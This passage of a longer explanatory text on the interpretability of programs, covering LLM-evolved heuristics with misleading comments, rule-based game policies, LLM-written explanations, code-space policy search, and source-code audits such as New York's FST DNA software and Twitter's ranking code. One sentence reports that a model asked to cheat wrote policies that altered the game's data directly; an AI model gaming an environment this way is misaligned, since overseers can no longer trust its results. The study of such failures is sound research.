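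A commenter who works on probabilistic programming pointed out that people usually design the set of possible models so that its parts have meaning. For instance, an algorithm that learns programs for drawing handwritten characters can only combine parts that people have already chosen. The commenter also mentioned game engines and epidemic simulators, which people wrote and can interpret even though they are too large for any one person to understand. One objection was that a learned model of the whole world might be a billion times more complicated than one of handwriting, and that nobody knows how to label its parts automatically.

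On this view, the important difference is between models that people design and models that an algorithm learns. Someone could choose a meaning for every neuron in a network and set the weights to match, but people don't build neural networks this way in practice.

Wentworth is right that a label proves nothing about what a node represents. But he goes too far when he treats this as the whole of interpretability, because a reader of the renamed arrest list can still answer three of the six questions. Where a label comes from also matters. The inputs to the arrest list come from criminal records, so an investigator can find out what the records count as a prior offence. A node that an algorithm creates during learning has no such source to check, so people have to work out its meaning by experiment, as they would for a neuron.

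### A comment that contradicts its code

When a language model writes a program, it usually writes the names and comments too. These comments can be wrong, as one is in EoH's bin-packing program from the last chapter. Herrmann and Pallez reprint the code, which includes this line:

```python
adjust = np.where(diff > (item * 3), comb + 0.8, comb + 0.3)
```

According to its comment, this line is an adjustment "to penalize large bins". All the bins have the same capacity of 100, so "large" can only mean having a lot of free space. `diff` is the space that would remain after adding the item, and `comb` is another part of the bin's score. The line adds 0.8 to the score if the remaining space is more than three times the item's size, and 0.3 otherwise. Since the item goes in the bin with the highest score, the line favours bins with a lot of free space, contrary to the comment.

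This can change which bin the program chooses. Suppose an item of size 20 arrives and the only bins have 75, 85 and 100 units free:

| Free space | Space left after adding the item | `comb` | Added | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 55 | 1.98 | 0.3 | 2.28 |
| 85 | 65 | 1.90 | 0.8 | 2.70 |
| 100 | 80 | 1.79 | 0.8 | 2.59 |

The program chooses the bin with 85 units free. Someone who believed the comment would expect the two roomier bins to lose points, and would predict that the program chooses the bin with 75.

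Another comment in the program uses the name "utilization term" for the item's size divided by the bin's free space. The name sounds like a measure of how full the bin would be. An item of size 40 in a bin with 50 of its 100 units free gets 0.8, although the bin would end up 90% full.

A false comment doesn't change a program's score, so it can survive the search as long as the code beside it performs well.

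Accurate names would not have solved the whole problem. Herrmann and Pallez also give a formula from earlier research on the order in which a computer cluster should run its tasks:

log₁₀(r) · n + 870 · log₁₀(s),

where r is the time a task is released, n is the number of computers it needs and s is its size. All three names have clear definitions, but they don't explain why the formula multiplies n by a logarithm or where the 870 comes from.

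### Readable rules that choose between neural networks

A name can also stand for something that nobody can read. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, present NEXUS, a system for playing video games. In the game Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that shoots enemies, rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. One version of NEXUS makes its main decisions with a short Python function, which amounts to this rule list:

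1. If oxygen is low or the submarine has collected all the divers, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight enemies.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue divers.
4. Otherwise, fight enemies.

Each action in this list is the name of a *skill*, a separate neural network that chooses the submarine's moves. A language model writes a reward function for each skill, and training adjusts the network to earn more of that reward. "Surface" therefore describes what the researchers trained the network to do. The rules show when the network takes control, but not whether it will get the submarine to the surface before the oxygen runs out.

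Emunds and colleagues claim to explain why the system selects a skill and what they trained the skill to achieve, but not how the skill works. Their evidence that the names fit comes from measuring what the agents did in the games, where the networks learned most of the intended skills.

The limit also affects how to interpret their measurements of complexity. They compare NEXUS with NUDGE, an earlier system whose rules choose individual moves:

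| | Rules | Conditions | Average checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS | 4 | 4 | 3 |

As the researchers point out, these counts leave out the neural networks. NEXUS's set of rules is much shorter partly because it leaves the choice of moves to the networks. The researchers have not yet tested how well people understand NEXUS's agents.

The conditions are names too. The threshold for "low" oxygen is in another function, and Emunds and colleagues expect users to check and adjust such thresholds when a language model has written the code.

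In another version of NEXUS, the rules only determine which skills are allowed, and an additional neural network chooses among them. These rules allow the submarine to surface when oxygen is low, but they allow it to fight at all times. Someone who reads "if oxygen is low, surface" as an instruction would be wrong, because the submarine may keep fighting. The researchers acknowledge that such choices are only partly interpretable.

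### Explanations written by language models

When code is hard to read, researchers sometimes ask a language model to explain it. Xu, Liu and Ong (2025) do this in *EvoSpeak* for formulas that schedule jobs in a simulated factory. The formulas come from genetic programming, which repeatedly modifies and combines formulas and keeps those that perform best. They can use 13 features, such as an operation's processing time or the number of operations waiting for a machine, and often become long and deeply nested.

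The method uses ChatGPT 4.0 at two stages:

1. The model receives some existing formulas, the meaning of each symbol and the scheduling goals. It describes patterns in the formulas and writes new ones as a starting point for the search.
2. After the search, it receives the best formula and writes a report explaining it in ordinary language.

The method has no step that checks this report against the formula's decisions, but it needs one because the model can describe a formula incorrectly. In a sample from the first stage, the model presents one formula as an example of scheduling by slack, the spare time a job has before it is due, and writes that the formula uses "slack and transport times". The formula contains transport time and five other features, but none of them is slack or the due date.

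The same sample cites another formula to show how a job's weight, or importance, affects decisions. In two places, that formula multiplies a term containing the weight by `NIQ - NIQ`. This is a feature minus itself, which is always zero, so the weight has no effect there. The explanation may still be correct, because the weight also appears elsewhere in the formula.

Xu and colleagues planned to assess the explanations for clarity, usefulness and fidelity to the formulas. They report results on the quality of the schedules, the features in the formulas and the diversity of the formulas. They acknowledge that the language model's output may be biased or inaccurate.

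Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, had ChatGPT-4.1 explain a much shorter program. Their method, ProRL, learns when to use each of several standard scheduling rules. Unlike the skills in NEXUS, these rules are simple enough to state in full. "Most work remaining", for example, picks the job with the most total processing time left. The program uses this rule whenever

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0.

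AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations that are available, while JD and ST measure how unequal the remaining times of jobs and operations are. LD stands for "machine load balance", with the formula

LD = (largest load − smallest load) / largest load.

Despite its name, LD is zero when the loads are equal and rises as they become more unequal. "Load" is also misleading, because the printed definition counts only a machine's shortest operation, or operations if several tie for shortest.

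ChatGPT-4.1 correctly reported that many available operations favour "most work remaining" and that a high ST counts against it. But it summarised the program as using this rule when many operations are available and "resources are balanced". If "resources" means machines, as it normally does in scheduling, the second condition is backwards, because LD has a positive weight.

For example, suppose the other four quantities are all 0.5. The left side of the condition is then 0.79·LD − 0.16. If LD is 0.1, so that the loads are nearly equal, the result is −0.08 and the program doesn't use "most work remaining". If LD is 0.5, the result is about 0.24 and the program does use that rule. The prompt included the formula for LD, so the model had the information it needed to avoid the mistake.

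Hu and colleagues suggest checking that explanations like this one mention only quantities that the program contains and match the sign of each weight. They do not report using this check, and they describe studies with people as a valuable next step.

The check would catch the EvoSpeak sample's claim that a formula uses slack, but it might miss the mistake about balance. A checker that relied on names would find a positive weight on "machine load balance" and accept the claim that balance favours the rule. To find the error, the checker has to use the formula for LD, or run the program with equal and unequal loads.

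Both papers used fairly old models, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. Neither paper tested whether people could use the explanations to predict what the code would do. Researchers could also reverse the sign of one quantity's weight, keep every name the same, and ask for a new explanation. If the description of that quantity's effect stayed the same, it would be wrong for one of the two programs.

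## Control policies written as code

In NEXUS, short rules decide which neural network controls the submarine. A policy can also be ordinary source code that chooses every move. A person can then work out what the agent will do in any one situation, but not necessarily how it will behave over a whole game or journey, because each action changes the situation the agent faces next and the policy's code does not show how.

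### One thermostat rule with two sensors

Two equations describe an agent at work. At each step t,

aₜ = π(oₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ).

The policy π maps the agent's observation oₜ to an action aₜ. The environment f maps its current state sₜ and that action to a new state, which the agent then observes. A person can read π when it is written as readable code, but closed-loop behaviour depends just as much on f and on what the agent observes.

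A thermostat's whole policy might be to turn the heating on if the reading is below 20 degrees and off otherwise. Suppose a room starts at 19 degrees, warms by half a degree per minute with the heating on, and cools at the same rate with it off. One thermostat with this policy reads the current temperature. Another receives readings that are three minutes old, and uses 19 until the first one arrives.

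| Minute | Room with immediate readings | Room with old readings | Old reading | Heating in the second room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 | on |
| 2 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 19.0 | on |
| 4 | 20.0 | 21.0 | 19.5 | on |
| 5 | 19.5 | 21.5 | 20.0 | off |
| 8 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 21.5 | off |
| 10 | 20.0 | 19.0 | 20.5 | off |
| 12 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 19.5 | on |

Both thermostats follow the same rule, but the first room settles between 19.5 and 20 degrees, while the second swings between 18 and 21.5 degrees in a 14-minute cycle. At minute 10 the second room is at 19 degrees with the heating off. Anyone who doesn't know that its thermostat reads 20.5 degrees would think the rule had been broken.

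Anyone who knows the delay and the heating rate can work this out by hand, but most environments are too complicated for that. If the environment is also a program, the policy and environment together form a larger program, and Rice's theorem applies to it. Bastani and colleagues still proved that their repaired tree never loses at simplified Pong, because they included the ball's motion in the calculation.

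### Programs that play against each other

Researchers usually train policies by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network by trial and error. In a newer approach, a language model writes the policy as source code, a computer runs it, and the model uses the results to write a better version.

Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, apply this to two-player games, where the environment includes an opponent. They build up a pool of programs in five steps:

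1. Play the programs in the pool against each other and record the average scores in a table.
2. From the table, calculate an equilibrium mixture. This is a set of probabilities for picking programs at random, such that no program in the pool beats the mixture on average.
3. Give a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rules of the game and the source code or descriptions of the opponents. Ask it for a program that does as well as possible against the mixture.
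4. Test the new program against the mixture and, in some versions of the method, have the model improve it.
5. Add the program to the pool and start again.

In symbols, step 3 looks for a *best response*, a program π that maximises

E[u(π, π′)], where π′ is drawn from the mixture σ

and u(π, π′) is the score of π against π′. An older method has the same steps but trains a neural network to find the response.

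The first game was rock-paper-scissors, repeated for 1,000 rounds. Random play cannot lose on average, but it also gains nothing from opponents with predictable habits. Hennes and colleagues tested the final mixtures against 43 programs that people had written, mostly for past competitions:

| Method | Average score | Worst average loss to one opponent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written programs, up to ten revisions each | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
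| Written programs, improved by AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Neural networks in place of programs | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
| Language model that picks every move | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |

The written programs did far better than the neural networks but did not beat the best earlier result, a difference of 155.2, which a larger language model achieved by picking every move. A model used this way has to run 1,000 times per game, while a finished program needs no language model.

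The second game was 100 hands of Leduc hold'em, a simplified poker with a six-card deck. The opponents were a program that always calls, one that always folds when it can, and one that plays a strategy that is nearly unbeatable in a single hand. AlphaEvolve's mixtures scored 44.9 on the difference measure, compared with 39.8 for the nearly unbeatable strategy and −45.0 for the neural networks.

### What the researchers read in the programs

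Hennes and colleagues ask whether their policies are "demonstrably more interpretable" than neural networks. Their evidence is their own reading of the best program for each game.

The best rock-paper-scissors program contains 32 predictors of the opponent's next move. Each predictor's vote is weighted by the fifth power of its score, so one with twice the score of another gets 32 times the weight. A reader can see that the program will quickly come to rely heavily on whichever predictor has been doing well. But the predictors' scores depend on the match so far, so the reader can't predict the program's 500th move without working through the first 499.

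The poker program estimates how much a raise is worth:

value = p × pot + (1 − p) × V,

where p is the chance that the opponent folds and V is the expected gain or loss if the opponent calls. Suppose the pot is 10 chips and the program has a weak hand, with V = −6. If the opponent folds 90% of the time, a raise is worth 8.4 chips. If the opponent folds 10% of the time, it loses 4.4. The program learns p as it plays, so the same lines of code lead to constant bluffing against an opponent who always folds and none against one who always calls.

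A reader can foresee two opposite patterns of play from one formula, which is an advantage of readable code. But both opponents are very simple. Against an opponent that also adapts, p would depend on how the opponent responds to the program's own bluffs.

Even against simple opponents, AlphaEvolve's mixtures produced a result that the formula does not suggest. They earned 110.3 on average against the program that always calls, well above the nearly unbeatable strategy's 62.1. Against the program that always folds, they earned only 42.0, while that strategy earned 57.4. These figures are for whole mixtures, so the one program the researchers describe may have done better.

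### Why reading the programs does not give the mixture

Someone who understands every program in a pool still has to calculate how often the equilibrium mixture picks each one. For example, suppose the pool contains three one-line programs, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. If every win is worth one point, the mixture picks each program a third of the time.

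Now suppose a win with rock is worth two points. One might expect the mixture to pick rock more often, but the new probabilities are 1/4 for rock, 1/2 for paper and 1/4 for scissors. To check this, calculate each program's average score against the mixture:

- Rock loses 1 point to paper half the time and wins 2 from scissors a quarter of the time, so it averages 0.
- Paper wins 1 from rock a quarter of the time and loses 1 to scissors a quarter of the time, so it averages 0.
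- Scissors loses 2 to rock a quarter of the time and wins 1 from paper half the time, so it averages 0.

No program beats the mixture, yet the text of all three programs is unchanged. The mixture's probabilities come from the table of scores.

In this example a person can fill in the table from the rules. For programs like the one with 32 predictors, a computer has to play the matches. Hennes and colleagues ran 20 rounds of their method, which produces 21 programs and 210 pairings. Each new program can also change the probabilities of all the others.

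### What reading and running revealed in other studies

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write policies for groups of ten agents. In one game, Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple they collect, but apples grow back only if the river is clean enough. An agent loses one point each time it cleans. All ten agents run the same program, which takes the agent's number as input.

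In one program, four of the agents clean when waste covers more than a set share of the river, such as 15% for Agent 0. The other six have a threshold of 200%, which waste can never reach, so a reader can be certain that they never clean. Gallego also found by reading the code that one policy for a second game, Gathering, divides the map into territories and never has an agent fire at a rival.

However, the thresholds don't show whether four cleaners are enough to keep the apples growing. Gallego had to run the policies to measure how much reward the group earned per step, how equally the agents shared it and how late in the game they were still finding apples.

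The language models needed these measurements too, although they had the code. The same low average reward can result from too few agents cleaning, so that the apples run out, or from too many agents spending points on cleaning. These faults need opposite corrections. Apples running out early indicates the first, and unequal rewards indicate the second. Gemini's final programs for Cleanup earned the group 1.79 points per step when it was given only the average reward between versions, and 2.75 when it was also given the other measures. Gallego did only three independent runs under each condition, and the results of the two conditions overlapped.

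In a separate test, a model that was asked to cheat produced policies that altered the game's data directly. An inspector therefore has to check what a policy's code changes as well as which action it returns.

*Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct evidence that runs contain information that is hard to get from code. Its method evolves Python programs, each with a short written account of its strategy. It extends EoH, the search method that produced one of the bin-packing programs, by adding pictures of each policy in action. GPT-4o-mini wrote programs for two tasks, landing a simulated spacecraft and driving a car round a track.

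On the driving task, where 100 means completing every track, policies evolved with pictures averaged 98.1 on the training tracks and 96.4 on test tracks, compared with 89.8 and 79.3 for policies evolved without them. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model the same starting groups of landing programs to improve over two generations. The best program's score rose by 1.2% when the model had no record of the runs, by 3.6% when it had the spacecraft's path as a list of coordinates, and by 4.4% when it had pictures and instructions to analyse them.

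In these results a language model read the code, and people might get more or less from it. The results show only that this model made better changes when it could see what had happened. The information may still have been possible to derive from the code.

Behaviour in the landing task also varied with the starting conditions. A score above 1 means the spacecraft landed safely every time. The policies evolved with pictures averaged 1.09 on the five training cases but 0.82 on ten test cases.

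### When the environment's code is readable too

If behaviour depends on both π and f, one remedy is to read both. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) test this in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model*, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex running GPT-6 Astra. They call the source code of a simulated environment a *readable world model*. Codex reads this code to learn how actions change the environment and what earns a reward, then writes a policy. The running policy receives only the usual observations.

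On six tasks in which an agent follows instructions in a grid of rooms, Codex wrote policies from reading alone, without running any of them or seeing any examples, and they succeeded in every test. In another grid world, the source code showed that each inner wall has exactly one doorway. A policy that used this fact to infer walls it had not yet seen reached the goal in 28.4 moves on average instead of 34.4.

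But access to the code did not always help. Across 16 tasks where Codex could test its policies, those written with access scored higher than those written without it on eight tasks, lower on three and the same on five. The benefit was much clearer on a simulated kitchen task with few complete examples to learn from. Policies written with access finished all four jobs in 92% of trials, compared with 3% for those written without it.

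Codex also could not always predict what a policy would do, even with both texts. Its first policy for a two-legged robot failed because the robot's body moved ahead of the supporting foot before the next step, making it fall. Codex found the fault by examining failed runs and lowered a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 in two rules. After this change, the robot stayed upright until time ran out in the illustrated run.

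The video game StarCraft II provided a test much like the thermostat with the slow sensor. Zhang and colleagues left the policies' text unchanged and altered only how far each soldier could see. They also had Codex revise each policy once from the source code, without running it:

| Battle | Sight range | Wins with the original policy | Wins after the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 soldiers against 9 | 15 | 98% | 71% |
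| | 9 (standard) | 85% | – |
| | 5 | 4% | 2% |
| 8 soldiers against 9, of two types | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| | 9 (standard) | 100% | – |
| | 5 | 6% | 34% |

The policy for the second battle won every game at the standard range and almost none at the shortest. Revising it from the source code helped, but in the first battle the same procedure made that battle's policy worse at both ranges.

The researchers attribute the losses at short range to the policies' reliance on information about nearby soldiers. Another possible cause is that the printed code for the second battle multiplies each observed distance by 9, the standard sight range, to convert it into map units. If the game reports distances as fractions of the current sight range, an enemy two units away would appear to be 3.6 units away when the range is 5. One type of soldier normally retreats from enemies closer than 2.8 units, so it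 would often stay put when it should retreat.

The same policy also produces teamwork that no line of its code describes. Five soldiers attacked one enemy together and then switched to another, although each ran its own copy of the program and chose its target separately. The rule for choosing targets gives distance ten times the weight of health, so soldiers standing close together tend to pick the same enemy. How close they stand depends on how the battle unfolds.

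### Testing whether people understand

None of these four papers tests whether people can predict what a policy will do. Hennes and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and Gallego rely on their own readings of the code. Hu and colleagues showed their policies to 20 graduate students with a background in computer science, who said they could understand the code and found its comments especially helpful.

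That is weak evidence, since the developers in Scalabrino and colleagues' experiment often claimed to understand code but then answered questions about it wrongly. Comments that seem helpful can also be false, as in EoH's bin-packing program.

*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) proposes an automatic measure of interpretability. One language model describes a program in ordinary language, and a second tries to rebuild the program from the description. The score is how similarly the rebuilt and original programs behave. This test is stricter than asking readers whether they understand the program, because a vague or false description will usually produce a different program.

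But the measure tests whether a description captures the policy, and a reader may need to know more than that. "Turn the heating on below 20 degrees" perfectly describes the thermostat. A model could rebuild the rule exactly from it, and the rebuilt thermostat would behave like the original with either sensor. The description would get the highest score even if nobody realised that the temperature in the second room would swing between 18 and 21.5 degrees.

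Researchers could directly test whether people can predict a policy's behaviour from its code. They would give people the policy, a description of the environment and a starting state, and ask them to predict the state some steps later. Comparing their accuracy with that of people who had watched recorded runs but had not seen the code would show how much reading the code adds.

### Editing, replaying and testing a policy

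Code makes a policy easier to correct, even when people can't foresee how the policy will behave. Codex repaired the walking robot by changing one number in two places. Hu and colleagues suggest that an expert who sees a car brake too late could edit the lines that control braking and return the program to the search, though they do not report trying this.

A good edit may require knowledge of the environment. An engineer who knows about the thermostat's old readings could have it estimate the current temperature first:

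estimate = old reading + 0.5 × (minutes on − minutes off, over the last three minutes).

Applying the same 20-degree rule to this estimate keeps the room between 19.5 and 20 degrees. The correction works only if the delay and heating rate are right.

Programmers can also replay a recorded run. If a policy has no random element, the same observations and internal memory produce the same actions, and an execution trace shows which lines led to each one. A recording can also show where an edited policy would first have acted differently, but not what would have happened next, because a different action would have led to different observations.

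Programmers can test each branch of a policy separately. They can give the StarCraft policy an observation with an enemy 2.7 units away and check that the soldier retreats, without waiting for that situation to arise in a battle. A neural network has no such list of branches to test. These tests find mistakes in single decisions but can miss faults that develop over time. The thermostat rule passes both of its tests, at 19.9 and 20 degrees, but its temperature swings would show up only in a run with the slow sensor.

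## What source code audits have found and missed

Auditors examine systems that other people built and operate, so they first have to find out whether the code they received is the code that made the decisions. Even if it is, the system's behaviour may depend on settings and data that the operator has withheld.

### What an auditor needs besides the code

Suppose a lender gives an auditor this line of Python:

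```python
too_much_debt = debt / income > settings["debt_limit"]
```

The line of code looks like the debt test in the loan tree, but the limit is in a separate file, and the lender may have changed it since the decision in question. The result also depends on the version of Python. For an applicant who owes $30,000 and earns $50,000, Python 3 calculates a ratio of 0.6, but Python 2 gets 0 because it rounds down when it divides whole numbers. With a limit of 0.4, the line flags this applicant's debt only under Python 3.

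To reconstruct a single decision, the auditor needs:

- the version of the program that ran, and of any other software it relied on;
- the settings and, for a learned model, the learned rules or weights;
- the applicant's data as the program received them;
- anything else the program used, such as the time or a random number;
- a reliable record of the run.

Kroll, Huey and colleagues point out in *Accountable Algorithms* (2016) that the source code of a machine-learning system may contain only the learning method. The rule that decides people's cases comes from the data, so an auditor can read all the code without seeing that rule. Logs of a system's runs can also be unreliable, because they are ordinary files that someone can rewrite. Intruders often rewrite them to hide what they did, so operators who need trustworthy logs restrict access to them or send them to a separate computer.

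### Why publishing the code is neither enough nor always necessary

Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to hold a decision-maker to account, although many legal scholars have proposed transparency as the remedy for unfair automated decisions.

Being able to read code doesn't guarantee understanding its behaviour, partly because experts overlook faults in code they can read. Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, came from a common programming mistake that went unnoticed for two years in software anyone could inspect. Commercial tools for finding this type of mistake also missed it, because its structure differed slightly from what they were built to detect.

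Running the program helps, but nobody can test every input. Kroll and colleagues recommend combining testing with reading the code. If the code shows that a program treats a whole class of inputs alike, one test covers the class.

Publishing a program also doesn't show that an official used it. In a visa lottery that draws random numbers, for example, an official could rerun the program until a favoured applicant won, then announce that result. The code would be fair and could have produced the announced result. If a system changes often, the published version may also be out of date before anyone has analysed it.

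Publication can also do harm. If a tax authority revealed which details trigger an audit, tax cheats would avoid them. Publishing the inputs to loan decisions would expose the applicants' finances.

Kroll and colleagues therefore propose that decision-makers prove they followed a fixed procedure, even if they keep the procedure secret. They call this *procedural regularity*. Their method relies on a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string of characters calculated from a file, which works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can work out the file's contents from the string, and its owner can't later produce a different file that matches. An agency would use commitments as follows:

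1. Before it knows who will apply, it publishes a commitment to its decision rule.
2. For each case, it publishes commitments to the applicant's data and to the outcome.
3. It adds a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that anyone can check. This proof establishes that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed outcome, but reveals none of the three.
4. If someone challenges a decision, a court can order the agency to open the envelopes and can check that their contents match the commitments.

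A lottery program can calculate all its random numbers from one starting number, called a seed. The agency could build the seed from a number the applicant chooses and one the agency committed to beforehand. Neither side could then control the draw, and a court could repeat it exactly.

These proofs would show that an agency applied one rule to everyone but, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, not that the rule was any good. The loan tree could pass every check and still approve heavily indebted applicants because they had paid late. The proofs also wouldn't reveal false data. The method works best when engineers design a system for it from the start, but auditors usually have to examine systems already in use.

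### The DNA program that discarded evidence

In 2010 New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a program for interpreting samples that contain DNA from two or three people. It compares two explanations of the evidence:

LR = P(evidence | the suspect contributed DNA) / P(evidence | the suspect did not).

This number is the *likelihood ratio*. FST calculates one for each of 15 places in the genome, called loci, and multiplies them together. A result below 1 suggests that the suspect did not contribute. The office describes results from 1 to 10 as limited support for the suspect having contributed, 10 to 100 as moderate, 100 to 1,000 as strong and anything higher as very strong.

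The office refused for years to let defence experts examine the program, even confidentially. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, describe what happened after a federal judge ordered it to hand over the source code in 2016. The experts found a function that did not match the method the office had described in sworn testimony and published papers. In outline, it does this:

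```
for each locus:
    for each of four population groups:
        add up how common the variants in the sample are in that group
        if the total is 0.97 or more, drop the locus
```

Buckleton and Curran (2020), in *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software*, describe the rule in the same way, but say it applies only to totals above 0.97. The function's own comments contain the same small mistake.

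Dropping a locus can harm or help a suspect. Suppose the ratios for 14 loci multiply to 300, which counts as strong support. If the ratio for the last locus is 0.2, the full result is 60, which counts as moderate support, so dropping that locus harms the suspect. If the last ratio is 5, the full result is 1,500, which counts as very strong support, so dropping the locus helps the suspect.

The office added the function soon after FST went into use in April 2011. The variants' shares at a locus should never add up to more than 100%, but sometimes they did. The office dropped any locus that came close to the limit instead of correcting the cause. It did not tell the state commission that had approved the program. An official later swore that the change had not needed approval because it "did not affect the methodology of the program".

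Matthews and colleagues tested that claim by running FST with the function on and off. They used 439 mixtures that the office had made from the DNA of known people. The function dropped at least one locus in 104 of them. In 1,245 comparisons with true contributors, it changed the verbal label 36 times. Three results that had correctly pointed towards a contributor now pointed away, and one wrong result became correct.

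The researchers then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed, making 28,000 comparisons. Their results include these false matches:

| Support for a false match | Function off | Function on |
|---|---|---|
| limited | 18 | 14 |
| moderate | 4 | 7 |
| strong | 0 | 1 |
| very strong | 1 | 1 |
| total | 23 | 23 |

The function left the number of false matches unchanged, but the number of those matches with at least moderate support rose from five to nine. Matthews and colleagues found no evidence that the office had meant to disadvantage defendants. The effect was small overall, though a changed label could matter a great deal to an individual defendant. Police and prosecutors had used FST in about 1,350 investigations.

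The fault was easy to see in the source code because any programmer could follow the function, but measuring its effect required running the program on samples with known answers. An expert who could run the program might have noticed without the code that its results differed from those of the published formula, but the office had refused to provide a working copy as well as the code.

If someone had checked, the kind of commitment that Kroll and colleagues propose would have revealed that the office had changed the program after its approval, but not whether the change mattered.

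Access to the code mattered at each stage. The first experts worked under a court order that kept their findings secret. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports that Judge Valerie Caproni lifted the order after the news organisation argued that the public had an interest in the code. ProPublica then published the code, which allowed Matthews and colleagues to run their tests.

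Experts examining TrueAllele, a competing program, faced a similar obstacle. They were at first supposed to take notes with pen and paper, but later won the right to an electronic copy they could run, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021).

Matthews and colleagues suggest that public laboratories use their buying power to prevent such disputes. A laboratory could favour suppliers that share their test results and lists of known faults. It could also ask for programs that process many samples automatically. FST lacked this feature, so the researchers had to write extra software to test it on a large scale.

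### Care rules that a contractor coded wrongly

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. A nurse filled in a long questionnaire about each person, and fixed rules then assigned that person to a group with a set number of hours. The rules used no machine learning, and a specialist could follow them on paper.

Many people lost hours although their health had not improved. Some went to Legal Aid of Arkansas, which sued the state. The lawsuits revealed two faults in the contractor's software. It used a version of the rules that left out problems related to diabetes, and it handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. The cerebral palsy error gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few.

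Reading the code alone might not have exposed either fault, because a program that omits a condition can look complete. An auditor would have had to compare the code with the rules it was supposed to follow. The people affected knew neither the code nor the rules, but they could see that the results made no sense.

The answers to the questionnaire were another problem. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who led the case, has described an assessor who recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person's foot had been amputated. Even a perfect copy of the rules would have given the wrong result for an answer like that.

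### The ranking code of Twitter and X

In March 2023 Twitter published much of the code that selects and orders posts in its "For You" feed. In the main ranking step, a neural network estimates how likely the user is to take various actions, such as liking a post or reporting it. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Twitter's documentation gave the weights in use that April, including these:

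| Action | Weight |
|---|---|
| like | 0.5 |
| retweet | 1 |
| reply | 13.5 |
| reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 |
| report | −369 |

A reader can calculate from this table that a 10% chance of a like adds 0.05 to a post's score, while a 1% chance of a reply that the author engages with adds 0.75, or 15 times as much.

However, Twitter withheld the trained network and its training data, so outsiders couldn't calculate the probabilities they needed to work out where a particular post would rank. Twitter also left out the code for choosing advertisements and some code related to safety.

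Readers of Twitter's code soon noticed that it labelled posts by whether the author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk, the company's owner. Twitter's engineers replied that they used the labels only to collect statistics, and they removed the labels. Readers could confirm from the code that the labels had existed, but not what the staff had done with the statistics.

In January 2026 the company, now called X, published code for a newer version of the feed. Its documentation states that the feed now relies mainly on a transformer based on the language model Grok, and that engineers have removed all hand-designed features and most hand-written rules. The program still adds up weighted probabilities, but that first release omitted both those weights and the trained model. Readers therefore couldn't compare how much a reply and a like counted, which they could do with the 2023 release.

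Both releases let outsiders trace the order in which the system finds, filters and ranks posts, but neither proves that X's servers run the published code. To find out whether the feed promotes angrier posts, researchers would have to compare what real users see with posts from the same accounts in chronological order.

### How many known faults reviewers find

Audits of real systems show which faults people found, but not how many they missed. To measure that, researchers can give reviewers a program whose faults the researchers already know.

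Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security faults (*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, 2013). None of the developers found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and developers who reported more real faults also tended to report more false ones.

Hiring several reviewers should help. If each has an independent one-in-three chance of spotting a fault, five reviewers will all miss it about 13% of the time. In practice, their chances are probably not independent, because a subtle fault is hard for everyone to spot. Many readers missed Heartbleed for this reason.

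In a later experiment, 146 developers reviewed a program that didn't properly check the data it received. Many who missed this fault found it after the researchers told them it was there, so part of the difficulty was knowing what to look for. But 60 developers still couldn't find it. The defence experts who reviewed FST had an advantage over these developers because they could compare the code with a published description of what it was meant to do.

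Reading and running a program also tend to expose different faults. Researchers searched an open-source medical records system for faults in four ways. They found the most with automated scans of the source code, but more of the severe ones by having people attack the running system. Each method found some faults that the others missed.

### What a person must be told about an automated decision

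Most people affected by a decision have neither the code nor the skills to audit it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what a company must tell them under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law.

A mobile phone company refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't afford it. The agency told her that it had weighted certain facts about her equally, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. This didn't explain the refusal, and an Austrian court found that the agency had not told her enough.

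A second Austrian court had to decide what the agency should disclose. Its expert recommended giving CK the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of other scores calculated with the same rule over about a year, so that she could check this information.

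The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how. The agency can't avoid this duty by pointing out that its calculations are complex.

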